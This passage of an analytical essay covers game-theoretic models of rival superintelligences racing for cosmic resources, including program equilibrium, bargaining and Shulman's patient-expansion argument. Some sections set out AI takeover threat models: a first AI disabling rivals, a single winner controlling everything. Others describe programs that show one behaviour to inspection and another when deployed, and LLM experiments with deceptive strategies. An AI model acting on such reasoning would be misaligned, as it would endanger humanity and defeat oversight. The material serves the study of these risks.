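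Expansion to other stars would come later still. A power that controlled most of the Sun's energy could probably stop its rivals from launching probes, and then the interstellar race that Hanson modelled would never start.

### When a lead widens and when it fades

The formula 2^(L/D) assumes equal growth rates. Sytsma (2026) instead models growth that depends on each side's technology, how widely it uses that technology, and how much hardware it has. His RAND report, *Decisive Economic Advantage*, defines the term as a situation in which an early lead reinforces itself until the follower can no longer restore the balance. The leader then has the capacity to dominate, whether or not it intends to.

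The core of the model is simple when hardware is plentiful. Let x be the leader's advantage in the quality of its AI, and z its advantage in how widely it uses AI. Once the initial head start is over, they change at the rates

x′ = βz − ax and z′ = ρx − bz.

The leader learns how to improve AI by using it widely, and β is the rate of this learning. Better AI is worth using more widely, and ρ measures how much more. Copying erodes the leader's advantage in quality at rate a, and its advantage in use fades at rate b as the follower adopts AI too. The lead grows if βρ > ab. For example, if both advantages would fade at 20% a year without this feedback, the lead still grows when β and ρ are both above 0.2.

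The lead also grows if a is negative, meaning that better AI speeds up AI research so much that the gap in quality widens by itself. This is the model's version of an intelligence explosion. A hardware shortage limits how widely the leader can use its AI, but it doesn't necessarily help the follower, because the leader can spend its higher income on more hardware and keep the follower short of it.

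Sytsma ran thousands of simulations in which the leader had a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. In about a fifth of them, the gap eventually closed. In 39% to 62%, depending on the head start and on how quickly investment responded, the leader's income was at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years. If a leader that far ahead invested a tenth of its income in hardware, it would spend ten times the follower's entire income each year. In the remaining runs, the gap widened slowly, and the leader was only about 30% richer on average after 20 years.

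In this model, a longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often the two sides converged. The feedback between technology, use and investment determined whether a lead lasted, and the head start mostly affected its size.

The percentages reflect the assumptions more than what is likely. Of the runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 96% included an intelligence explosion, and Sytsma drew the rate a evenly from a range in which five eighths of the values produce one. A reader who thinks such an explosion unlikely should expect far fewer extreme gaps. The feedbacks produced such a gap without an explosion in only 82 runs.

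He also tested what the follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. A moderately strong package of restrictions on the leader's chips, supply chains and infrastructure prevented a 100-fold gap in about two thirds of the cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 6% of those with one. Even the strongest package prevented the gap in just 12% of cases with an intelligence explosion, or about 25% if the follower acted earlier. An embargo therefore works best before the leader looks dangerous, when it is also hardest to justify. The model leaves out alliances and war, both of which could matter a great deal.

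### Rivals that attack or join forces

Economic growth takes time, and rivals may not wait for it to settle matters. In a draft called *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask whether the first powerful AI to pursue its own goals would disable the others before they could protect themselves. In their basic model it succeeds if

attack time < lag + defence time.

The lag is how far the second AI trails the first. Both need the same time to become capable of attack or defence, so that period cancels out. Suppose an attack takes about 30 days to prepare, a defence takes 3 and the lag is 15. The second AI is almost always ready to defend itself in time, and the chance that one AI ends up as the only power is about 0.3%. If the lag is 60 days and an attack takes 6, the first AI almost certainly wins.

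If the laggard strikes first, it wins only if its attack time plus the lag is shorter than the leader's defence time. Attacking the leader is therefore a poor option unless defence is slow, and it exposes the laggard to an attack it could have spent that time preparing for.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect that leaders will usually attack unless failure would leave them much worse off, but two changes to the model make attacks less attractive. An AI that doesn't know whether it is ahead must consider that a more advanced rival might attack it, which makes defence more valuable. Adding rivals has a similar effect, because a would-be sole ruler must disable every one of them and any of them might attack it. Several powers are therefore more likely to survive when there are many rivals and none is sure who is ahead.

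The model rules out bargaining on the grounds that AIs might have reasons to misrepresent their strength and no way to commit to keeping a promise. If the laggard gives the leader resources in exchange for being left alone, the leader can take them and attack anyway. The paper accepts that large gains from trade might give the leader a reason to keep its word, which would make it more likely that several powers survive.

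Weaker powers can also join forces against the leader. If all of them grow at the same rate, it takes 2^(L/D) late starters to match the leader, where L is the leader's head start and D is the doubling time. With a one-year head start, two late starters are enough if capacity doubles every year, but matching the leader would take about 4,000 of them if it doubles every month. A balance of power among AIs could last a long time in the first case if the coalition held together, but would be hopeless in the second.

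Large empires have had trouble controlling their own officials and provinces, which limited how far they could expand. AIs might have much less of this trouble if copies of one system share its aims and can exchange information quickly. An AI that had already grown larger than all its rivals combined might then keep growing when an empire would have broken up. But if its growth slowed before then, its rivals would have time to catch up or combine.

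Whether one power takes everything therefore depends mostly on how long its lead is compared with the time it takes to double capacity or build a defence. A single winner is more likely when growth is very fast and there are few competitors. Several powers are more likely when capacity takes a year or more to double and leads are a few months, unless one of them can attack successfully or its growth feeds on itself as in Sytsma's model.

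### What a single winner would change

A decisive winner would end the commons problem. Like the sole owner of the fish stock, it could use resources at whatever pace suited its aims, as long as it kept its distant probes under control. The contest may already have wasted some resources, since the losers' defences and half-built factories might be of little use to the winner. If the contest ended early, nearly all of the cosmic commons would still be intact.

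The winner would also decide how all the resources were used, and other AIs and humanity would have only what it chose to leave them. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suppose, as an illustration, that each new AI has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. A single winner would then have a 90% chance of not sharing them. If many powers survived, about a tenth of them would be on humanity's side and could form coalitions, although people might be caught in the fighting between the rest. A single winner that wanted to consume everything would do so even without a race, while one with better aims might conserve the stars for billions of years.

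## The case that superintelligences would agree to share

If no single winner emerges, several superintelligences of similar strength may want the same stars. In the earlier example, two AIs that raced to a star system worth 100 netted 30 each, while two that travelled slowly got 50 each. The race destroys 40 of the 100, which they can keep by agreeing not to race. This holds even if one wants to fill the system with computers and the other with gardens, because both get less if they burn part of it on the way. The exception is an AI with locust-like values, which wants to burn resources as an end in itself.

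Since hardly any rival in such a race wants the waste, that waste should be easier to fix than a conflict between their goals. The rivals would still have to find terms they all prefer to racing and trust each other to keep them.

### What a deal is worth

The rivals don't need to be equally strong for a deal to benefit both. Suppose the stronger AI expects to win a share p of a system worth V by racing, and each side would use up resources worth c in the race. The stronger AI would net pV − c, and its rival would net (1 − p)V − c. Both would therefore prefer to racing any deal that gives the stronger AI between pV − c and pV + c. If V is 100, c is 20 and the stronger AI would win 70% of the system, it should accept anything above 50, and its rival should accept anything above 10. When racing uses up few resources, the range of acceptable deals is narrow, but both sides also lose little if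 the talks fail.

Talks can fail if both sides are too confident. If each expects to win 75% of the system by racing, each will demand at least 55%, and no division can satisfy both. If each expects to win 65%, each will demand only 45%, so a deal is still possible. Superintelligences might forecast a race well enough to agree on the odds, but Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's two objections to bargaining would remain: each AI has a reason to exaggerate its strength, and each may be unable to commit to keeping a promise.

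Better technology could help with both problems. People cannot show a negotiating partner how they will decide, but as *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out, programs can be fully transparent to one another. An AI that revealed its code to a rival could prove how strong it was and what it would do once the rival had held back. Revealing its code might also expose its weaknesses, so it would want the rival to do the same at the same time.

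### Programs that read each other

The basic idea dates back at least to *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), which describes two programmers deciding whether to let the public use their disk space. Each would prefer to keep their own space private and use the other's, so they face a prisoner's dilemma. Each programmer submits a program that makes the decision, and each program can read the other. Tennenholtz's solution is a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

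If both AIs in the star race submit this program, both travel slowly and get 50. If one submits a different program, its rival races and the AI that switched gets at most 30. Neither AI can gain by replacing only its own program, which makes the pair of programs a program equilibrium. Unlike restraint based on patience, this works even if the two AIs never meet again.

The rule is brittle, though. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that even an irrelevant change, such as an added comment, makes two such programs defect against each other. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) compare a population of these programs to an all-out war between incompatible cliques. Two superintelligences from different developers would have to agree on the program's exact text beforehand.

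A program could run the other program to see what it does, instead of comparing texts. But if both programs do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids this by having the program cooperate outright with a small probability, and otherwise copy what the other program does when facing it. If that probability is 5%, the chain of simulations ends after about 20 levels on average. Two such programs always cooperate, because the chain ends in cooperation and every level above copies it. However, a program that always defects can exploit such a program 5% of the time.

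### Two harvesters and a proof

Barasz and colleagues describe a program, FairBot, that cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects.

FairBot's rule could help the two users of the fish stock described earlier. At a discount factor of 0.6, they could not sustain restraint, because grabbing alone was worth 75 and permanent restraint only 62.5. Suppose each user permanently hands its harvesting over to a program that follows FairBot's rule. Each program keeps to a quota of 25 units per period if it can prove that the other will always keep to its own, and otherwise takes everything it can.

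This looks circular, since each program seems to be waiting for the other. Let A be the statement "Program 1 keeps to its quota" and B the statement "Program 2 keeps to its quota". The argument then goes like this:

1. If A has a proof, B is true. Program 2 searches for a proof of A and keeps to its quota if it finds one.
2. If B has a proof, A is true, because Program 1 works the same way.
3. If "A and B" has a proof, then A has a proof and so does B.
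4. So if "A and B" has a proof, "A and B" is true.
5. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic from 1955, applies to any formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic. If the system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", it can prove P. Line 4 has this form, so "A and B" has a proof.
6. Both programs find the proofs they need, and both keep to their quotas.

Löb's theorem seems to prove too much from too little, but its proof is short. Let P be the statement "A and B". Logicians can construct a sentence L that means "if L has a proof, then P is true". Suppose L has a proof. Anyone can check that proof, so there is also a proof that L has one. Combining this with L gives a proof of P. By line 4, P is true if it has a proof, so P is true. This reasoning proves that if L has a proof, then P is true. That is what L means, so L has a proof, and therefore P is true.

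A user would gain nothing by submitting a program that grabbed the fish, even after a hundred periods of restraint. No sound proof could show that such a program would always keep to its quota, so the other program would grab from the start, and the user would get at most 50 instead of 62.5. The programs can therefore sustain restraint between users who would be too impatient to sustain it without them.

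Both programs hold back, though it may seem just as consistent for both to grab, because each needs a proof to hold back and no proof to grab. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, study the reverse rule, which is to hold back unless there is a proof that the other program will grab. This rule sounds more trusting, but two programs that follow it both grab, because the same reasoning now produces a proof that the other will grab. When a program that follows this rule meets one that follows FairBot's, the first holds back and the second grabs.

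Barasz and colleagues show that two versions of FairBot can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages and, in many cases, even if they use different formal systems. Real programs cannot search for proofs forever, but a version of FairBot with a long enough limit on its search also cooperates with itself. Duclaux and colleagues have checked this result with Lean, software that verifies every step of a proof.

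FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, which Barasz and colleagues consider a waste. They prefer PrudentBot, which cooperates with copies of itself and with FairBot but exploits unconditional cooperators. An AI that promised to hold back regardless of what its rivals did could lose its share to a rival that acted like PrudentBot.

Proving how a few lines of code will behave is far easier than proving how a superintelligence will behave. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, calls formal verification of a general program written by an adversary "hopeless in practice". When a tournament in 2013 gave arbitrary programs access to each other's source code, the top three ignored the code and played at random. Superintelligences would be much better at writing proofs, but their rivals' code would also be more complicated. They might do better to put simple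 programs in charge of their harvesters and prove how those programs will behave, as long as no one could override the programs later.

### The code shown must be the code that runs

An AI could show its rival a program that travels slowly and then load a faster one after launch. Duclaux and colleagues prove that this kind of cheating removes the benefit of transparency. If each player can always switch to a program that looks the same to the other but acts differently, the only stable outcomes (leaving aside random choices) are those of the original game, which in the star race means that both AIs race.

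A rival's program that can recognize a test could behave well on every test input and do something else in the real situation. To rule this out, the AIs might build the hardware together, or let each other inspect it for as long as it controls anything important. Inspection would be much harder for probes many light-years away, because reports would be years out of date when they arrived.

Imperfect inspection may be enough for cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight simple programs playing the prisoner's dilemma, in which programs that earned more became more common. Each program received a signal that removed part of its uncertainty about which opponent it faced. When programs required only a 50% chance that the opponent was one they would cooperate with, every simulated population ended up cooperating fully once the signal removed more than 14% of the uncertainty.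 The threshold rose to 48% when programs required an 80% chance, and when they required certainty, only full transparency worked.

The simulated players could choose only from those eight programs, so none could design a new one to look harmless. Rival superintelligences would have a strong reason to design such programs, so they would probably need more transparency to cooperate than the simulated players did. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium at every level of transparency, because a program that always defects gives its opponent no reason to cooperate.

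### Language models that read each other's programs

AI systems can already play simple versions of these games. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave language models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names, and 84% when they scrambled every name in the code. The models did worse on strategies that involved chance.

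In a second experiment, copies of the model Kimi K2 wrote programs that played against each other and revised them after reading their opponent's previous program. The researchers told some copies to maximize their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. The deceptive copies didn't do much better than their opponents, and the cooperative ones lost only moderate amounts to the others.

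The researchers used the average scores to work out which type would spread in the long run, and the answer depended on the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, all-cooperative populations were stable, but so were all-deceptive ones. In a game where players collected coins on a grid, and taking a coin of the other player's colour cost that player two points, the plain score-maximizers took over from any starting mix. The coin game is closer to a contest over resources, so this result is less encouraging. The programs also read their opponent's code mostly in the first round and later relied on what had happened in earlier rounds, a history that rivals who met only once would not have.

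Glass replaces programs with short written strategies. One player has an endowment of 60 and can split it equally or keep everything, and the other has no say. A language model reads both players' strategies and decides what the first player would do. Glass presents this as contact between two civilizations, one so far ahead that it can take whatever it likes.

In a tournament of nine strategies, the winner shared with anyone who would share with it. The strategy that always shared finished eighth, and the one that always took everything finished last. When the winning strategy played against itself, its rule allowed either both players to share or both to take. It had no proof to decide between these outcomes, and the language model making the decision chose to share. Three different models agreed on at least 93% of all decisions.

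However, the tournament's rules favoured sharing. Each extra unit was worth less to a player than the one before, so receiving one share made up for giving about five. Every strategy also spent as much time in the weak position as in the strong one. A superintelligence that knew it was the strongest and expected to remain so would not have this reason to share. Other experiments, including *CoopEval* (2026), have tested arrangements such as contracts and reputation.

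### One successor with two owners

Two AIs could avoid watching each other by building a single successor that pursued both their aims and giving it control of everything they owned. In the fish example, the successor would be a sole owner, which would need less patience to conserve the stock than two users would. The AIs would have to examine the successor together while they built it, and make sure that neither kept back enough resources to start the contest again.

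According to a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, if the owners have the same beliefs about the world, the successor should maximize a weighted sum of how well it satisfies each owner's aims, with fixed weights. With any other rule, it would miss chances to help one owner without hurting the other.

If the owners have different beliefs, however, Critch and Russell (2017) prove in *Servant of Many Masters* that the weights should shift over time towards whichever owner predicted events better. Suppose two AIs start with equal weights, but one thinks there is an 80% chance that a certain star system is rich in metal, and the other thinks there is a 20% chance. If the successor finds plenty of metal, the AI that expected it should have four times the other's weight. Both would accept this rule in advance, because each expects to gain from it.

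If a 10% increase in resources is worth the same to each owner however much they already have, then weights of four to one give them 80% and 20% of the resources. After three findings in a row that each favor the same owner by four to one, the ratio is 64 to 1, and the other owner has less than 2%. An owner could end up with almost nothing even if nobody cheats. If the owners value every additional unit equally, even a slightly larger weight could give one of them everything. They might then prefer to fix each owner's share from the start, even if this means giving up some bets that both would have wanted to make.

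*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, a 2017 paper, considers two nations deciding whether to share a very powerful AI system. If the terms are unattractive or bargaining is too difficult, they may build separate, competing machines. The same could happen between AIs. They would probably bargain faster than nations do, but an AI that expected to pull ahead soon might prefer to wait.

### Which split they would agree on

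Game theory is less useful for predicting how the rivals would divide the gains. Tennenholtz proves that program equilibria can produce any achievable outcome that gives each player at least the minimum the others could hold it to. In the star race, that minimum is 30. For example, the programs might have one AI race 40% of the time while the other never raced, which would give the first AI 62 and the second 30. The programs would enforce this split as they would an even one, by racing against any AI that submitted a different program. An AI might try to commit to an unfair program first, leaving its rival to accept the terms or race.

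The AIs might look for a division that both could regard as fair. For example, they could pool their matter and divide the benefits. Any useful activity produces entropy (roughly, disorder), which a civilization has to put somewhere. The entropy a black hole can hold grows with the square of its mass. If black holes are the best place to put entropy, matter is worth more when its owners pool it.

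Suppose one owner has a mass of 1 and the other a mass of 2. Alone, they can produce 1 and 4 units of entropy, but together they can produce 3² = 9. Cooperation adds 4 units, and both owners are better off under any split that gives the first more than 1 and the second more than 4.

The Shapley value gives each participant the average amount it adds across all possible orders of joining. If the smaller owner joins first, it adds 1 and the larger adds 8. If the larger joins first, it adds 4 and the smaller adds 5. The smaller owner therefore gets (1 + 5)/2 = 3, and the larger gets (8 + 4)/2 = 6.

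In this case, each owner's share is also proportional to its mass. That isn't true in general, as the following table shows.

| How value grows | Value alone | Value together | Shapley value | Proportional to mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the square of mass | 1 and 4 | 9 | 3 and 6 | 3 and 6 |
| With the cube of mass | 1 and 8 | 27 | 10 and 17 | 9 and 18 |

In the second row, the smaller owner would prefer the Shapley value and the larger would prefer a proportional split. The larger could also cheat under the Shapley value by splitting itself into two owners with a mass of 1 each. Each of the three equal owners would then get 9, giving the two halves 18 between them instead of 17. An AI that can copy itself could do this easily. Dividing in proportion to mass prevents this, but only works if everyone contributes the same kind of thing, and it is unclear how to compare a tonne of iron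 with a better probe design.

The Shapley value is the only rule that divides the whole gain, gives equal shares to participants who contribute equally, gives nothing to those who add nothing, and gives each participant the same total whether projects are divided separately or together. But the shares depend on what each participant could get alone. In the earlier example, the stronger AI would net 50 from a race and its rival would net 10. The Shapley value would give them 70 and 30, so the stronger AI would get more because it was better at racing. Humans who had nothing to offer the AIs, and no way to resist them, might get nothing.

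### Restraint without negotiation

Rivals that cannot talk to each other might still hold back if they expect others to follow the same norms. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses this possibility in a draft, *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024). The cosmic host is his term for whatever beings have the most influence on the largest scale, such as advanced alien civilizations, other superintelligences or a god. He thinks such a host probably exists and may have its own norms.

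Bostrom suggests several ways these norms could arise. Advanced civilizations might come to want similar things as they developed. If they could meet, they might develop norms as people do. Even if they couldn't, they might predict each other's choices and adjust their own. A superintelligence might then hold back around our Sun because it expected more powerful beings elsewhere to treat it, or things it cared about, according to how it had behaved.

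A related argument is about focal points, which are choices that people make because they expect others to make them too. Two people who lose each other in Paris and can't communicate might both go to the Eiffel Tower. If civilizations that had never met all tried to agree on whether stealing is wrong, they would probably answer yes, because any complicated society needs stable expectations about who controls what. The same reasoning applies to relations between civilizations, and no equally simple argument favours stealing.

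But a civilization could recognize this as the common answer and still steal. Stealing might also mean little to a superintelligence made of millions of copies that freely took resources from each other. And civilizations that agreed to share might still disagree about how to enforce it. In Glass's tournament, two successful strategies favoured cooperation but took from each other. One took from players who shared with everyone, because their generosity supported exploiters. The other took from anyone who would exploit those generous players.

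Norms might also not settle how resources are divided. Bostrom thinks they could let each civilization use part of what it controls for its own purposes, but he doesn't say how large a part. He lists several ways to divide influence over the norms, including one vote per civilization, one vote per unit of energy, and extra votes for those that arrived earlier. A norm against stealing also wouldn't settle who owns an unclaimed star. If civilizations agreed that the first to reach a star owned it, they could respect each other's property and still race to claim unclaimed stars.

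## The case that patient rivals would waste little even without an agreement

Two civilizations racing for unclaimed stars might waste little of them even without an agreement. In 2012 the researcher Carl Shulman imagined such a pair, starting near each other at about the same time in an otherwise empty universe. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people leading rich and happy lives, while the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. Although the Locusts would devote no resources to happiness, Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive, because they could put happiness off. They would expand at close to top speed until they reached the most distant accessible galaxies, and only then start creating the lives they wanted.

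If that works, the Eudaimonians end up with about half of the reachable universe. The Locusts would still burn whatever they claimed, since they have no other use for it. But if both rivals wanted something besides expansion, they could both wait, and most of the stars might survive the race.

### Carrying a purpose across the universe

A probe needs star maps, a great deal of technical knowledge, and an AI that can steer it and build more probes. Shulman guessed that all this might take up many exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes), and that instructions for what to do after the expansion might add only a billionth to it. A billionth of 100 exabytes is 100 gigabytes, enough for very long instructions. The instructions could also be very short, such as an order to obey messages that follow behind the frontier.

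The extra instructions would weigh little. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) gives DNA's storage density as about 9 × 10²⁰ bits per gram, so 100 exabytes stored that densely would weigh less than a gram. A probe's engines, tools and shielding could weigh far more than its memory, so Shulman supposed that the extra instructions might slow it by one part in a trillion. Over ten billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would fall 0.01 light-years behind the Locusts and, travelling near the speed of light, arrive about four days after them.

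Four days could still matter, because whoever lands first gets the system. Shulman answered that random delays would outweigh so small a handicap, since meteorites, supernovas and uneven distances between stars would hold up both sides. This requires the handicap to be small compared with the random variation in arrival times. If the gap between the two sides' arrival times varied randomly with a standard deviation of one year, the Eudaimonians would still reach 49.6% of the systems first. If the instructions slowed them by one part in a billion instead, they would arrive ten years late and lose almost every time.

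The delay also grows with distance. In a universe with endless free resources, the faster probes would eventually surround the slower ones and take nearly everything beyond them, however small the handicap. But at one part in a trillion, the Eudaimonians would fall ten light-years behind only after travelling ten trillion light-years. The universe is expanding, and distant galaxies recede faster than near ones, so probes can reach only those within some billions of light-years.

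### Keeping the purpose intact

The Eudaimonians' plan fails if the probes they send out stop pursuing its original purpose. In Hanson's model, aims can change from one generation to the next, and selection then favours the fastest colonists. Living things make many errors when they copy themselves, but computers can compare several copies of a file and correct the differences. Suppose there are five copies, and a given bit has an independent one-in-a-million chance of damage in each. A majority vote among the five will be wrong about once in 10¹⁷ times. The chance of even one wrong bit in 100 gigabytes is then less than 1 in 100,000.

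Human institutions have nothing like this. In *Why might the future be good?* (2013), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that a foundation can outlive its founder only by hiring new staff, whose values gradually replace the founder's. He expected machines to change this by letting each generation choose the values of the next. But error correction protects only against accidents, so an AI might still reinterpret its instructions or decide to rewrite them.

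### When burning stops paying

The Eudaimonians would burn resources too, at first. Suppose that burning one star system adds one in a thousand to their chance of claiming all the free systems ahead. Burning it is then worthwhile only while more than a thousand free systems lie ahead.

Locusts who had fallen behind would keep consuming resources. Shulman imagined them taking solar systems apart to build rockets with a one-in-ten-trillion chance of catching up with the frontier. They might also turn clusters of galaxies into telescopes, to advise the colonists in front on how to travel a trillionth faster.

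Because volume grows with the cube of distance, most of the reachable universe is near its edge. If burning resources was no longer worthwhile once the frontier was halfway to that edge, seven eighths of the volume would still lie ahead of the frontier.

But this doesn't rule out a wasteful race for systems both sides could reach. In the earlier race for a star system worth 100, each AI used up 20 because a faster AI could claim territory the other would otherwise have taken, and both would do the same however patient they were. Shulman's conclusion therefore also requires that using more resources adds little speed, which is plausible for probes already close to the speed of light.

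### Hanson's reply

Hanson replied that the plan could work for colonists who controlled a large fraction of the initial frontier. They would have to compete as aggressively as everyone else and use a system for their own purposes only once it had fallen too far behind to affect the race. He added that this takes a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

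Hanson also pointed to his 2008 chapter, in which some colonists stop racing outward and settle behind the front. He says those who settle earlier can fill more of the empty systems nearby. The Eudaimonians would need to time their stop well, because they would lose territory at the front if they stopped too early and behind it if they stopped too late.

Shulman's answer also assumes that somebody wants to build patient probes. Another commenter doubted this, since the builders would get nothing from happiness created billions of years later. Shulman replied that the first launches would require mobilizing huge resources, and that probes promising defence, scientific information and eventually something worthwhile would attract more support than the less exciting Locust replicators. A superintelligence that already cared about the far future would not need to attract support.

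Patience may also spread by itself. Suppose two investors both earn 5% a year, but one spends 1% of their fortune each year and the other spends 3%, so their fortunes grow at 4% and 2%. After a century, the patient investor is about seven times as rich as the other, and after a thousand years, about 270 million times as rich. *Why might the future be good?* argues that selection generally favours patience rather than selfishness, because agents who care about the long run have the same reason to survive and gather resources, whatever their goals.

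This can be reconciled with Hanson's claim that frontier colonists will not wait for slow returns. An agent that cared only about the distant future would also hurry at the frontier, because if it arrived late, it would lose everything farther on. It would differ from a Locust only in wanting to stop eventually.

A commenter on Christiano's essay objected that machines with stable, far-sighted aims might be too inefficient to survive competition with other designs, at least in the form people can build soon. Christiano thought that a competitor unable to reason about the future would be weak in the long run, and could win only by doing something irreversible, such as killing everyone else. It would have to act early, before its more patient rivals gained the advantage.

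### One launch to every galaxy

Shulman and Hanson both imagined colonists who hop from one star or galaxy to the next. Armstrong and Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed launching probes from a single solar system directly to every reachable galaxy, which would avoid nearly all the hops.

Their plan begins on Mercury, with one square kilometre of solar panels. Automated mines turn the planet into more panels, which orbit the Sun and supply power for faster mining. This uses up Mercury in about 31 years. Fixed launchers such as coilguns, which accelerate objects with magnets, then fire the probes, so each probe carries only the fuel it needs to brake on arrival. Its payload is a replicator that weighs about 30 grams, including its AI and manipulator arms. The replicator lands on a planet or asteroid, builds a set of solar collectors around the local star, and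 sends probes to all the other stars in its galaxy at almost the same time.

| Launch speed (fraction of light speed) | Braking engine | Farthest reachable galaxy, at today's distance (billion light-years) | Galaxies reachable | Probes per galaxy | Launch time if all the collected sunlight powers it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | Fission | 4.0 | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes |
| 0.80 | Fusion | 7.6 | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours |
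| 0.99 | Antimatter | 13.3 | 4.1 billion | 40 | 2.3 hours |

These times are based on panels that capture a third of the Sun's output, with half of that energy ending up in the probes. If the replicator weighed 500 tons, launching would take about 900 to 11,400 years, still very short compared with the journey. Two rivals that rushed to launch first would therefore waste almost nothing in the race itself. They would use a few hours or a few thousand years of one star's light, and the other stars would be intact when the probes arrived.

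The plan also involves too few generations for selection to have much effect. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that two or three generations of replicators are enough to reach nearly every star. If one lineage left 1% more descendants per generation than another, it would gain only 2% over two generations. They reply to Hanson that such an expansion has no tendency to waste resources. In the earlier example of Hanson's model, the winning colonists flew 30 light-years at a time, so they would need over 3,000 generations to cross the Milky Way. By then, a lineage with the same 1% advantage would outnumber the other by more than a trillion to one.

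That reply deals with waste that evolves along the way. It doesn't protect against Locusts present at the start, because a short chain of accurate copies preserves their aims as faithfully as anyone else's. A direct launch also gives a large advantage to whoever launches first.

The plan's weakest points, by its designers' own account, are the amount of dust between galaxies and the efficiency of the rockets. The number of probes needed for one to arrive is

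R = e^(dAρ),

where d is the distance, A is the probe's cross-section and ρ is the density of dust grains large enough to destroy it. For the farthest galaxies at 99% of light speed, R is about 31, which Armstrong and Sandberg round up to 40. With ten times as much dangerous dust, R would be about 700 trillion. They say that reaching beyond the local group of galaxies would then become problematic, and colonists might have to go back to short hops and many generations. Dust within the Milky Way is already much denser than dust outside it, so they allow for a few staging points beyond its edge.

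*Relativistic Colonization*, a reply to their paper, argues that better probes would overtake theirs. A probe that coasts for billions of years does nothing useful on the way. The reply proposes probes that gather matter and multiply in flight, so that a swarm reaches every part of a galaxy at about the same time. Even if the coasting probe left 10,000 years earlier, it would settle only part of a galaxy 100,000 light-years across before the swarm took the rest.

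The swarm could also carry a society that improved its engines as it flew. Over a billion light-years, a probe that went from 99% to 99.9% of light speed near the start would arrive about 9 million years earlier. Each group would therefore have a reason to convert whatever it passed into fuel, and according to the post, much of the reachable universe, perhaps most, would be burned for nothing. Commenters doubted that such probes would be faster, because they would have to accelerate the matter they collected to their own speed. If they are wrong, rivals would again have a reason to race to burn resources, even though each galaxy is only one voyage away.

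### Copying whatever the rival does

Shulman's Eudaimonians keep up by doing what the Locusts do. Paul Christiano (2019) stated the general idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, for humans competing with unaligned AI, meaning AI whose aims conflict with theirs. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of flexible influence. Flexible influence, such as money or control of a star, is influence that its holder can later use for any purpose.

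The researcher Jessica Taylor had argued that if a large majority of powerful AI systems share human values, they can secure a large part of the universe. That argument needs Christiano's assumption, which he also wanted to use in an argument of his own. In *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*, Taylor considers n players who each choose an action and receive a share sᵢ of some total. No share is negative, and the shares always add up to the same amount:

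s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ = 1.

The game is also symmetric, so if two players swap actions, they swap shares. Suppose a coalition has 99 of 100 players and knows the remaining player's strategy, which may involve chance. Each member can use the same strategy, making any random choices independently. By symmetry, all 100 players then expect equal shares, so the coalition expects 99% of the total. In general, for any whole number k above 1, a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players can expect at least (k − 1)/k of the total.

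With two equal sides, k is 2, and either side can secure half by copying the other. Shulman's story is close to this case. The two civilizations are the players, their plans for expansion are the actions, and their shares are fractions of the reachable galaxies. The game is almost symmetric because instructions for later use add little to a probe. The shares add up to 1 because cosmic expansion limits how many galaxies the civilizations can claim.

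Smaller groups have no such guarantee. Taylor describes a game in which only the players who choose the most popular action receive anything. A majority can secretly agree on a random action, and the others will rarely guess it, so they usually get nothing. This fits Hanson's condition that patient colonists need a large fraction of the initial frontier. Even a majority may get less than its proportional share. A commenter pointed out that in some games a coalition with just under two thirds of the players can get no more than half.

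A player must also know what to copy. Two civilizations in different places cannot fly the same routes, so one would have to copy how the other turns its situation into a plan. Taylor notes that it isn't obvious how to do this. Copying also may not be enough against a rival that gains speed by burning galaxies the copier wants to keep, a possibility that Joe Carlsmith's 2025 talk *Can Goodness Compete?* raises.

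A fair share of influence does not guarantee a good result either. Wei Dai, commenting on Christiano's post, distinguished the claim that a group can capture similar influence from the stronger claim that this would lead to an acceptable outcome. The difference matters when competitors destroy part of what they compete for. In the race for the star system worth 100, the two AIs' payoffs add up to 100 if both travel slowly but only 60 if both travel fast. An AI that copies a fast rival still does as well as the rival, but 40 of the 100 is gone. Copying can thus secure the Eudaimonians half of the galaxies, but how much is left in them depends on whether burning resources soon stops being worthwhile, which requires a separate argument.

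## What a faster or earlier launch costs and what it gains

Physics partly determines how soon burning resources stops being worthwhile. No probe can reach the speed of light, and each step closer to it takes more energy and saves less time.

A probe moving at speed v has a kinetic energy of (γ − 1)mc², where m is its mass, c is the speed of light and γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²). The table gives this energy in multiples of mc², the energy that converting the probe's whole mass would release.

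| Speed (fraction of light speed) | γ | Kinetic energy (multiples of mc²) | Time to fly a billion light-years (million years) | Time saved over the row above (million years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 1,111 | – |
| 0.99 | 7.1 | 6.1 | 1,010 | 101 |
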